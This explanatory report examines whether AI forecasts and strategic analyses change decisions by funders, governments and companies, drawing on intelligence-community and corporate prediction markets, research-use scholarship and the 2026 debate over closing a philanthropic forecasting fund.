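# Do Forecasts and Strategic Analyses Change What AI Decision-Makers Do?

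## What would count as a forecast changing a decision?

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and with what effects. In the strict sense, a forecast is a stated probability or quantity for a future event, which someone can later check. Strategic analysis is a looser category that includes scenarios, threat models, studies of AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of ability) and other research meant to guide choices under uncertainty, often with few checkable numbers. Both are meant for the people who allocate money, set rules or choose what to build and release in AI. Whether those people act differently as a result is a separate question from whether the forecasts are accurate, and it is harder to settle, partly because "using" a forecast can mean several things.

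### Producers and recipients

A forecasting tournament puts the same questions to many people and scores their answers for accuracy. The organisers decide beforehand what will count as a yes, in rules called resolution criteria. Forecasters with top accuracy records over many tournament questions are called superforecasters. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters competed against AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots, a gap well within chance. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas an AI system can now match them on ordinary questions. For such questions at least, a shortage of skilled forecasters no longer explains much about why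 people go without forecasts.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. These markets became a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). They do less well on distant events. A bet on the 2040s ties up the bettor's money until then, and a bet on "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) needs a definition narrow enough for a referee to check. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that these narrow definitions probably make market timelines too short, because they are easier to meet.

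Expert panels survey selected specialists, sometimes repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes as a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Many of its questions ask for conditional forecasts, which predict an outcome assuming something else happens. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the round from June 16 to July 7, 2026, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. One-off surveys also collect expert forecasts, but the answers can depend on how a question is worded, which is a known weakness. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers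 gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the median moved to 2116 when the question asked about "full automation of labor" instead.

Scenarios describe how events might unfold, and some organisers turn them into exercises for officials to play through. In a series of RAND exercises in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

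Three groups of decision-makers receive these forecasts and analyses. Public and philanthropic funders choose which research and organisations get money. One of them, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built an influential AI timelines model in-house in 2020. Governments write laws, run agencies and plan for emergencies. AI companies decide what to train and release, and several publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities their models reach. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers "have historically underused forecasts", in part because an official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. Testing this claim requires defining what counts as using a forecast.

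### From reading to a better result

A forecast changed a decision if, without it, the decision-maker would have chosen something else, or done the same thing at a different time or on a different scale.

There are five steps between a forecast's publication and a good outcome, and they are easy to confuse: someone reads the forecast; someone cites it in a memo, speech or strategy; the decision-maker believes it enough to change their own estimate; the decision-maker acts on it; and the action leads to a better result than the alternative would have. No step guarantees the next. For example, a speechwriter may cite a report that nobody in the department believes. People can also skip some steps, as when an official acts on a number from a meeting without ever citing it.

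Scholars of research use have built similar ladders before. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked Canadian social scientists how far their work of the past five years had progressed. The researchers first sent results to practitioners, who might then read them, cite them, try to adopt them, be influenced by them in their decisions, and finally apply them. Of 1,229 respondents, 868 said they had at least sometimes sent results to practitioners, 630 had reached citation, 460 influence and 412 application. More than a quarter of those who reached citation did not report influence. These figures are uncertain because the researchers were grading their own success, "sometimes" was enough to pass a rung, and a professor may not know whether an official read and understood a report. The ladder also doesn't measure whether the decision turned out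 well.

People who want to measure influence often count citations because citation is the one step that leaves a public trace. The best tests of this method come from health policy, outside AI. In *Does citation matter?*, Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) gathered 86 documents on childhood obesity from the state government of New South Wales. They could not find public copies of 28 percent of the documents and had to request them from the health ministry. Only 21 of the 86 were both public and cited peer-reviewed obesity research, so an automated count of public documents would have missed most of the collection. Officials mostly cited research to support an argument or a choice of solution, and the team often could not tell whether the cited study had influenced anything. The team also found instances where officials had considered research without citing it.

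Citation counts err in both directions, and a newer study suggests that the errors do not cancel out. *From Evidence to Impact* (2026) searched clinical guidelines on diabetes for "token" citations, which appear in the reference list but are never credited in the text, and "hidden" citations, which are credited in the text but missing from the reference list. Both were pervasive. Hidden citations were associated with real effects on patients and carers, while token citations were associated with standing among scientists. Counting formal references would therefore have favoured prestigious research over research that helped patients. Citation counting is also better suited to guidelines than to other decisions, because guideline writers formally appraise evidence, whereas a grant decision or a model release need not come with a reference list.

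The last step, a better result, has to be assessed separately. *The utilisation of health research in policy-making* (Hanney, Gonzalez-Block and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes research publications, the policies they inform and the final outcomes, because a policy is only a step towards the outcomes people want. Luck also affects results. A funder who rightly believes that powerful AI is more likely than not to come soon, and spends accordingly, will still look foolish if it comes late. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the forecast helped, and judging fairly requires either looking at many decisions or calculating what the decision-maker could have expected at the time.

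### Three ways of using research

Most scholars describe this using terms from Carol Weiss, a Harvard researcher who spent decades studying what officials do with social science. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives her main categories. In instrumental use, an official applies a finding to a particular decision. In conceptual use, which is slower, research changes how people think about a problem and which solutions they consider possible. In tactical use, people use research to support or attack a position, including one they had already settled on.

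Most complaints that forecasts go unused are about instrumental use, which Weiss had good reasons to think rare. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 paper of the same name, lists the conditions that must all hold. There must be a well-defined decision and people with the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and someone must have identified what information is needed. The research must supply it in terms that match the choice, with clear and well-supported findings, and reach the decision-makers while they are still considering the issue. They must understand it, and it must not conflict with strong political interests. She called the expectation that all this would happen "wildly optimistic". Her list covers the usual explanations for neglected AI forecasts (distrust, questions that do not fit, bad timing), but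 the condition that there be an identifiable decision at all gets much less attention.

*Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss's 1987 address to evaluators, describes how decisions often just seem to "happen". People in many offices take small steps that close off options, and the resulting course of action looks like a decision only afterwards. They act on what they already know rather than look for evidence, so research reaches them only if it has already become part of what everyone takes for granted. Weiss reports that a single study rarely changed the programme it examined, but that decision-makers strongly believed ideas from research had influenced them. Conaway, a practitioner who has worked between research and education policy, quotes an earlier line in which Weiss makes a similar point, that officials use research less to reach solutions "than to orient themselves to problems."

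AI forecasts could have this kind of influence. An official might dismiss each new estimate of when AGI will arrive, but start to treat it as something to plan for after several years of estimates moving earlier. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts in a similar way, as material for building scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is. But slow influence has no quality control. Weiss warned that oversimplified and wrong ideas spread the same way, and that the result could be "endarkenment".

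Tactical use has the worst reputation. The political scientist William Gormley thinks, and the National Research Council agrees, that officials who use scientific information are more often justifying an opinion they already held than converting to a new one. Using a forecast this way can still change a decision. Suppose two factions in a ministry disagree about an AI bill, and one wins because it has a forecast to cite and the other has nothing. No one in the winning faction changed their mind, but the forecast passes the counterfactual test because the decision would have been different without it. If that faction would have won anyway, the forecast made no difference, though the two cases look the same from outside.

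### What a forecast can be worth

For the instrumental case, decision theorists use the value of information, which is how much better a decider can expect a decision to turn out because they learn something first. If nothing the decider could learn would change the choice, the information has no value for that choice, however accurate it is.

A small example shows how this works. All the numbers in it are invented. A funder has one grant to make and two options. Fast work, say on safeguards for the next generation of models, pays 100 units of benefit if powerful AI comes soon and 20 if it does not. Slow field-building, such as training new researchers, pays 30 if AI comes soon and 80 if it does not. Write *p* for the funder's probability that AI comes soon. The expected payoffs are

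- fast work: 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 80*p*
- slow field-building: 30*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 50*p*

The two are equal when 130*p* = 60, or at a probability of about 46 percent. The funder should build the field if the probability is lower than that and pay for fast work if it is higher.

| Probability that AI comes soon | Fast work | Slow field-building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 70 | slow |
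| 30% | 44 | 65 | slow |
| 40% | 52 | 60 | slow |
| 55% | 64 | 52.5 | fast |

A forecast that raises the funder's estimate from 20 to 30 percent increases it by half but doesn't change the grant decision, while one that raises it from 40 to 55 percent does. If we measured influence by how far beliefs shifted, the two forecasts would seem to have similar influence.

Now suppose a funder starts out thinking there is a 40 percent chance that AI comes soon. Without further news, the best choice is field-building, worth 60. With perfect information, the funder would always pick the right option, getting 100 if AI comes soon and 80 if it doesn't, for an average of 88. Perfect information is therefore worth 88 − 60 = 28. Real forecasts are worth much less. Suppose a study has a 40 percent chance of moving the funder up to 55 percent and a 60 percent chance of moving them down to 30. The funder then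 expects 0.4 × 64 + 0.6 × 65 = 64.6, so the study is worth 4.6. If the study could move the funder up to 45 percent at most, it would be worth nothing, because field-building would still be the best choice.

Even perfect information can change a funder's decision only if it fits the decision, the funder believes it, and it arrives in time. If each condition has an independent one-in-two chance of being met, the information's value drops to 28 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 3.5. Guaranteeing any one condition only doubles that, to 7. If the conditions tend to be met or missed together, perhaps because a forecaster who works near the funder meets all three and a stranger meets none, the value could be as high as 14.

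The calculation compares two fixed options, so it gives no value to an analysis that suggests a third, which is often what conceptual use means. It also assumes the payoffs are known, though a funder may be less sure of them than of the timeline. If fast work were worth only 60 when AI comes soon, the switching point would rise from 46 to 67 percent, and the forecast of 55 percent would no longer change the grant decision.

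### Why influence is hard to prove

Nobody sees what the funder would have decided without the forecast. Hanney and colleagues ask, for health research, whether the policy would have changed anyway. That question is especially hard to answer in AI because forecasts and decisions respond to the same news. Prediction markets often shift towards earlier dates after a major model release, which funders and ministers can see too. Spending would therefore track the forecasts quite closely even if the people who set budgets never read them.

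Researchers also cannot get many of the relevant documents. Newson and colleagues did not look for ministerial and cabinet briefing notes, the documents in which advice comes closest to a decision, because they expected secrecy rules to cover them. AI funders and companies also keep information confidential, and some of the claims that forecasts influenced them rest on conversations that outsiders cannot check. Confidentiality can hide failures as easily as successes, so the missing records are not evidence for or against the influence of forecasts.

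The remaining evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from the people who produced the work. *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom*, a review of studies on British health research, found that the main evidence of policy influence was grant recipients' own reports, citations in policy documents and case studies. The share of respondents who claimed an effect on policy was 73 percent in one survey and 13 percent in another, which covered researchers funded by the charity Asthma UK. Some of that difference is probably real, since the first group included projects for the body that writes national clinical guidance. But researchers who want another grant also have a reason to overstate their influence.

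Recipients' own accounts are limited evidence of whether a forecast changed a decision, because an official may sincerely credit a report that made no difference or forget one that did. The National Research Council doubts that users can tell how they used a piece of knowledge. Weiss observed that officials gain by being seen to consult evidence, because good decision-makers do so.

A dated record would be stronger evidence. In the invented example, the funder would have written a note before the forecast arrived, giving their probability as 40 percent, their intended grant as field-building, and 46 percent as the point at which they would switch. The record would then include a forecast of 55 percent and a changed grant. Even then, a striking new model released in the same week would leave some doubt about whether the forecast caused the change.

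## Why did governments and companies leave their own forecasting platforms unused?

Several governments and companies have run their own forecasting platforms. These cases leave somewhat less doubt than cases of outside advice, because staff could look up the forecasts and researchers had often measured their accuracy. Few of the questions concerned AI, but the cases show in unusual detail what officials and managers do with forecasts their own organisation has paid for.

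### The American intelligence market

US agencies have closed most of the forecasting programmes they started. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 since 1994 and gives closing dates for 11. Some of these were research projects or one-off contests that nobody meant to keep. One was a market in geopolitical events that the Pentagon's research agency set up in 2003 and closed the same year, after a controversy about people betting on national security.

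The best-documented programme is the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, launched it in 2010 on a classified network. Government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance traded using points, because real money could have created conflicts of interest. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

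IARPA also funded a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE, 2010 to 2015). Research teams competed to get the best predictions from a crowd whose members stated probabilities instead of trading. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters to resist common biases and to start from base rates (how often events of that kind happen), grouped them into teams, and gave extra weight to the superforecasters among them. Ciocca and colleagues report that the project beat the classified market by 25 to 30 percent, a figure they take from an interview with Tetlock.

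The evidence that the market beat ordinary intelligence analysis is weaker. It comes from a 2018 comparison by Stastny and Lehner, to which David Mandel replied a year later with a commentary titled "Too Soon to Tell". Such comparisons are difficult because intelligence reports mostly express probabilities in words. Under the intelligence community's 2015 standards, "likely" covers 55 to 80 percent, so anyone scoring a report must first decide what probability its writer meant.

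Analysts hardly used the market, whatever its exact accuracy. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it over its whole life, or one or two a year. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put ACE's crowd forecasts into a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material to analysts. The citation estimate is one person's, and citations miss some kinds of use, as they do in health policy. Some of the 4,300 traders probably used what they learned in their own work. But even five times as many citations would be tiny compared with the output of the intelligence community, which briefs the president every day.

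The market also never had a permanent operator. The National Intelligence Council agreed to take it over, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system fell outside their mandate, which was to research and develop new techniques. Funding ran out in 2020. Ciocca and colleagues compare this to what defence officials call the "valley of death", the gap between researchers finishing a technology and an operating department being willing to adopt it. They also fault some of the developers for advancing the science of forecasting without a clear user in mind.

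### What 25 officials blamed

Samotin and colleagues studied why the agencies made so little use of tools they had paid for. They took five possible obstacles from research on technology adoption, risk communication and bureaucracy, and interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to people who had served as ambassador or National Security Advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government.

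| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office has the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers do not see how to act on a probability |
| Perceived accuracy | 12 (48%) | Analysts and their readers do not know the track record, or doubt it |
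| Ease of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People do not trust a method they cannot follow |

Interviewees made two kinds of complaint about bureaucracy. Some said that no agency was responsible for spreading analytic tools across the whole community, and that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Others thought the market threatened people because it gave a junior analyst's view the same standing as a senior one's and could leave mid-level managers with a record of their mistakes. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, Tetlock similarly suggests that American tournaments lapsed because they had exposed the inaccuracy of seasoned professionals. This explanation is plausible, but Tetlock's own project produced much of the evidence of that inaccuracy.

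One interviewee explained the lack of interest by saying that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20 or 40 percent chance of happening. The hypothetical funder in the previous section would also make the same grant at either probability. Another interviewee thought that enthusiasts had made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful." If both interviewees are right, the agencies lost less by ignoring the market than one would expect from its accuracy.

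Doubts about accuracy often came from ignorance. One analyst said they "truly did not know it was valuable at all" and had assumed its users were bored and had no real work to do. Another interviewee thought the market had come too early, before Tetlock's 2015 book *Superforecasting* made such methods widely known.

The percentages are only a rough guide. The gap between the top three obstacles and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance, but the order within the top three could easily be, since it rests on differences as small as 15 people against 12. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts and people with ties to forecasting projects, so they heard little from analysts who had never encountered the market. They acknowledge that they collected perceptions, which may be wrong about causes.

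A larger problem is that the researchers mostly inferred the obstacles from suggested remedies. Their key question was how to make sure that new forecasting initiatives "get past the R&D stage and become more permanent programs", rather than why the market had failed. They also counted an answer towards an obstacle if even one of the three authors thought it relevant. A remark that a programme needs a powerful sponsor could therefore count as evidence that decision-makers had lacked interest, although it fits bureaucratic politics just as well. Samotin and colleagues suggest that the two obstacles are largely one problem, because analysts would have had a reason to cite the forecasts if senior people had asked for them.

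The wording probably also hid concerns about transparency, which only two people raised in answer to the main question. But when the researchers asked what information a report should include with a crowd forecast, most answers were about method, such as how the platform worked, who took part and what evidence they had. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which neither the market nor ACE systematically provided.

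Ciocca and colleagues report that most officials would rather have explicit percentages than words like "likely". This is compatible with the finding about lack of interest, because an official can prefer "60 percent" to "likely" and still have no decision that depends on that number. The two studies should not count as independent evidence. Both include 25 interviews, share an author, Horowitz, and quote a nearly identical remark about allied countries, so they evidently used at least some of the same interviews.

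Asked what would help, interviewees mostly wanted a senior official to champion the forecasts, and 60 percent would have required analysts to mention them. Ten named the office of the Director of National Intelligence as the best home for a new platform, and eight named the National Intelligence Council, which had already given one up. Of the 18 who had a view on secrecy, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, three wanted only a classified one, and six wanted both. Everyone favoured inviting allies. One person pointed out that analysts would have cited the market more readily if its output had met the rules for documenting sources in finished reports, which would have been easy to arrange.

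One interviewee wanted forecasting questions drawn from the National Security Strategy so that analysts would feel they mattered, while another wanted short-term questions so that analysts could quickly see results. A platform can include both kinds, but a government can learn little about its strategy from most events that will be settled within three months.

### Cosmic Bazaar

Unlike the American market, Britain's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, had an owner whose job was intelligence assessment. The government launched it in April 2020, and the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who oversees analytic standards across British intelligence, came to run it. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the platform's first year.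 About 200 took part regularly each month. Forecasters could choose from 30 to 40 questions at any time, on subjects such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or covid rates, and could use only public information.

By November 2021 the British platform had collected 19,000 forecasts, and Ciocca and colleagues proposed it as a possible model for the United States, praising its "amazing results in terms of its wide use". By "use" they meant people making forecasts, which doesn't show that anyone acted on them. The American market had collected ten times as many forecasts over its longer life, yet analysts almost never cited it. Arc Digital noted that the British results were not public and that it was too early to judge their impact.

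Cosmic Bazaar was still running in early 2023, with 2,000 forecasters. INFER (2023), an American public forecasting platform set up to inform the US government, announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their forecasters identical questions on biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet, and compare the answers. A researcher on the American side said both platforms had already had a positive effect on policy and decision-making, but the announcement contains no example. INFER closed the joint questions on January 1, 2024.

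There is little public record after that. In August 2024, Britain's Cabinet Office (2024) published a notice seeking an off-the-shelf crowd-forecasting platform for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice, which closed on September 22, only invited suppliers to express interest and did not commit anyone to a purchase. No resulting contract appears to have been made public.

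Cosmic Bazaar may have closed, but no public document confirms it. The notice does not name the platform, and is consistent with officials either replacing it after it ended or seeking a new supplier to keep it running. Somebody in the Cabinet Office still wanted crowd forecasts four years after the launch, which is evidence against the idea that British officials had simply lost interest. The notice is not evidence that any forecast changed a minister's decision.

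### Markets inside companies

Companies need less secrecy about sales forecasts than intelligence agencies need about war, so their prediction markets left better data. The main study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), examined markets at Google, Ford and the industrial conglomerate Koch Industries. Cowgill had helped create Google's, and both men had worked at one or more of the firms.

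Google let every employee trade on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, and its markets covered over 60 percent of those goals. Ford restricted its markets to staff with relevant expertise, who traded on weekly sales of six vehicle lines in some markets and on whether focus groups would like a proposed feature in others. Koch invited 58 people to trade on commodity prices, the economy and politics, and 57 did, making 220 trades each on average. The prizes were small. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on a raffle, Ford gave away a few $100 gift certificates, and Koch just publicised its best traders.

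The forecasts were good. At Ford, the market's mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and result) in predicting weekly sales was 25 percent lower than that of the company's existing experts. With so few weeks of data, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the markets were more accurate than in-house experts who had helped set up the questions. Traders at Google were too optimistic about the company at first, but this bias had faded by the end of the period studied.

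Cowgill and Zitzewitz also give two examples of apparent influence, which the intelligence cases lack. In one, Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily against success. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive joked about the lack of "brown-nosing" and announced that management had looked into the problem and changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire that quarter. The market may have helped, but management could already tell from the six failures that something was wrong.

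The other example is from Ford, which said in a 2011 press release that it had dropped a branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its features market. This is closer to the counterfactual test, since a specific choice followed a specific forecast. The features market was nonetheless one of the less accurate ones. Traders consistently overrated features that had mixed support among staff, and focus groups never liked those features enough to justify the ratings. Since traders tended to rate features too highly, a low price was probably still a fair warning. The sales market had a better record against experts, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz report no decision that it changed. The features market may have had more influence because it covered something Ford was about to decide.

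Few companies kept their prediction markets for long. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, by the forecasters Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, lists 27 organisations that had tried them, including Microsoft, Intel, Siemens and Goldman Sachs, and concludes that most stopped after a trial. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its collaboration with Caltech academics did, and Google's ended after its main advocates left. Koch is a partial exception, since its markets had run for five years and were still going when Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote.

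Google's first prediction market had attracted about 1,500 employees in two and a half years, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*. Its second, Gleangen, drew over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees in about a year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported. Yet Dan Schwarz, who worked at Google at the time, recounts in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) that it was hard to turn those predictions into anything decision-makers could act on. Gleangen had about seven times as many participants in less than half the time, so low participation can't have been the main obstacle.

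In 2021, Yagudin and colleagues reviewed internal prediction markets for Upstart, a lending company that was considering one, and advised against it. They are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than they are about why. Cost may be one reason. They guess that the time employees spent on Google's first market was worth about $1.5 million, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. Another possible reason is that managers might not notice if forecasts made decisions 20 percent better, and so would drop the market after the trial.

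They also doubt that the forecasts would change much. Traders at Siemens correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the company's planning tools suggested otherwise. But a manager who learns this may have no way left to fix the problem, or may already be doing everything possible to catch up. The review also cites the economist Robin Hanson, a leading advocate of prediction markets, who thinks companies avoid them because they are politically disruptive. In his example, members of a hiring committee say they want the best candidate for the company but really want the best one for their own faction, and a market would make that harder to hide.

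This pessimism could be wrong if companies with really valuable prediction markets kept quiet about them, but Yagudin and colleagues argue that such a useful secret would have spread as employees changed jobs.

Michael Story, a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that the obstacles Samotin and colleagues found are real, but that the emphasis on them is "self-serving on the part of the forecasting community" because it puts most of the blame on the customers. Enthusiastic leaders often ask him to help set up a platform, and he nearly always talks them out of it. If he is right, finding a senior champion would not have been enough to get these platforms used.

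Story argues that a forecasting tournament is a game whose players want fair, clear-cut questions, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a given date, but a minister wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do. Organisers who try to please both usually please neither. If forecasters only answer the questions on a platform, they can't warn anyone about a danger that nobody has thought to ask about. Running a platform also costs at least six figures, and most employees don't enjoy forecasting. Tournaments do show which people forecast well, so Story recommends them for finding talent. He also recommends them for subjects where people have strong reasons to lie.

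The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for a new American programme, gives some independent support to his point about questions. It acknowledges that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of policy relevance. That suited IARPA, which wanted to measure how accurate crowds are and needed many questions with clear answers. But it made the tournaments, which established the value of crowd forecasting, poorly designed to show whether officials would use it.

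Each side's explanation for why the platforms went unused fits what that side was offering. Story and the Samotsvety forecasters (a group that includes Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland) sell alternatives to the platforms. Story runs the Swift Centre, where skilled forecasters explain their reasoning in written briefings, and the Samotsvety forecasters list their own consultancy among the options for companies. Horowitz, one of the researchers who blamed bureaucracy, had campaigned for a new government platform.

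### How far this carries over to AI

These cases show that having many forecasters and good scores is not enough to make AI decision-makers use forecasts. The American market and Gleangen both had plenty of participants, and Ford's sales forecasts were at least as good as its experts'. The cases don't show which obstacle mattered most, because nobody ran two similar platforms and gave only one of them a permanent owner or better questions. Cosmic Bazaar comes closest to such a test, but its results are secret.

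AI forecasts also differ in accuracy from the forecasts on these platforms. In *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz told Collier that questions about the future of AI are among the hardest, and that the best forecasters do not do much better than chance on them. A funder who ignores a forecast of AI progress in 2035 may therefore just be sensibly cautious, unlike a director who ignored Ford's sales market, which had a good record.

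Some of the old obstacles have shrunk. If AI systems can match superforecasters on ordinary questions, an organisation no longer needs hundreds of willing employees or a prize fund. Story's objections about cost and unpopularity are then much weaker, and so is the complaint about clumsy software. His objection about questions still stands, and Schwarz told Collier that writing good ones remains a major bottleneck. A cheap AI forecaster also would not have found an office willing to take responsibility for the American market.

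Forecasts are also less likely to be used when more people stand between them and the decision. An American official would normally have seen the market's forecasts only if an analyst had put them in a report, and the analyst had little to gain by doing so. A large ministry or AI company may well have the same problem. A small foundation has far fewer people in between, and the person who reads the forecast may also recommend the grant.

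## Have forecasts changed how AI safety funders spend money?

AI safety funders ought to be easier to influence with forecasts than intelligence agencies. Many of their staff like thinking in probabilities, and the funders can change a grant without asking a legislature. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, says that its grantmakers often forecast how their own grants will turn out, to test and refine their judgment. It also paid other people to make and study forecasts, but in March 2026 it closed the fund it had set up for this.

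### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announced a forecasting programme in 2024, which funded platforms, tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects that promoted forecasting for high-stakes decisions. Its later *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline of February 6, 2026, offered about $8–10 million for AI systems that make forecasts or help people reason soundly. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund closed on March 30, but Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund.

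Neither announcement gives a reason. Coefficient Giving may have decided that forecasting had achieved too little, or it may have wanted forecasting proposals to compete directly with other work on AI. Its staff were worried about relevance before the closure. In the request for proposals, they asked for forecasts that guide action, and said that most people can do little with the news that a candidate's chance of winning an election has risen from 45 to 60 percent. But Coefficient Giving still makes forecasts about its own grants, so it probably doesn't think forecasting is useless.

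Sempere (2026) argues in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that prediction markets have always struggled to connect with real decisions. Sempere, a Samotsvety forecaster, also writes that he feels freer to discuss the funder now that a grant related to his newsletter will not be renewed. If other grantees hold back in the same way, the public record is missing some well-informed criticism.

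### The dispute over $100 million

Soon after the closure, a former top-ranked trader on the prediction platform Manifold published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). The trader, whom commenters call Marcus, writes for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Marcus estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and cannot point to demonstrably better decisions as a result. Donors to other causes, by contrast, can count hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria. Marcus thinks the funding continues because forecasting is fun and has become part of the community's culture.

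The $100 million is a rough figure. Marcus added up grants from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets and accepted a correction from the Swift Centre, which said it had never received the "millions" the essay attributed to it. One commenter put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Another guessed that only about $10 million a year of the community's AI and long-term money went to forecasting, even counting the scenario *AI 2027* and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Both the total and the list of successes depend on what counts as forecasting. Some defenders of the field named *AI 2027* as a success, but Marcus was mainly criticising crowd forecasts and prediction markets.

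The Swift Centre's representative agreed that funders had misspent most of the money on platforms and research. But he thought they had never funded the part that could change decisions, which is working directly with the people who make them. If he was right, the $100 million mostly tested whether producing more forecasts would create demand for them. The abandoned government and company platforms were already a reason to doubt that. His distinction between producing forecasts and working with decision-makers is sound, although the Swift Centre has an interest in this diagnosis because it earns most of its income from direct work with clients.

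Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), wrote the longest reply. By Marcus's count, FRI has received tens of millions of dollars in grants. Rosenberg admits that the impact of forecasting research "has been far from the dream" he had for it. He says that much of its influence is confidential, including advice to AI companies on their safety policies. He also objects to the comparison with malaria nets and would rather compare FRI with think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are just as spread out and hard to measure.

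Rosenberg argues that governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, so spending a very small fraction of that on better forecasts seems reasonable. If $15.9 million of forecasting informed $1 billion of other spending, it would pay for itself by making that spending 1.6 percent more effective. But the forecasts would have to reach the people who control the $1 billion and change some of their choices, which Marcus doubts.

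Rosenberg offers two pieces of evidence on grantmaking. FRI has completed research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its grants. A commission is better evidence than an unsolicited report, because someone at the funder presumably had a decision in mind, but Rosenberg does not say which grants changed. His other example, a public call for better AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do), can be checked.

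An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, took a middle position in the same discussion. The employee is a superforecaster and has investigated forecasting grants for the charity, but thinks effective altruists regard forecasting more highly than the evidence justifies. The employee sees little point in paying for more precision, since no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63 percent and one of 65. The employee sees a better case for paying institutions to adopt the habits that produce good forecasts, such as asking useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. Founders Pledge recently funded the start of a forecasting team at a security think tank for that reason, and nearly everyone the employee interviewed beforehand regarded the forecasts themselves as a side effect. The employee thinks it is too early to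 say whether such spending has worked.

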